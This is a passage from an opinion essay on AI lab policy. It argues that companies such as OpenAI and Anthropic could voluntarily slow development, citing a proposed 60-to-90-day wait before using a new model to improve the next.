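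The developers reply that a cautious company can fall behind a careless one, which is why Altman and Brockman want shared limits. Amodei likewise presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a legal framework, which he hopes to make more formal over time.

This is a good argument for a law, but until one exists, full speed is not the neutral choice. A company that trains its next model as fast as possible also sets the pace for everyone else without a democratic process. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can stop or delay some of their work without waiting for Congress.

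Amodei's essay gives a rough idea of how much a law would change one company's behavior. He thinks every developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, and Anthropic has agreed to try 14. If safety requires the longer wait, competition presumably explains much of the gap, and Anthropic could narrow it by promising now to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same.
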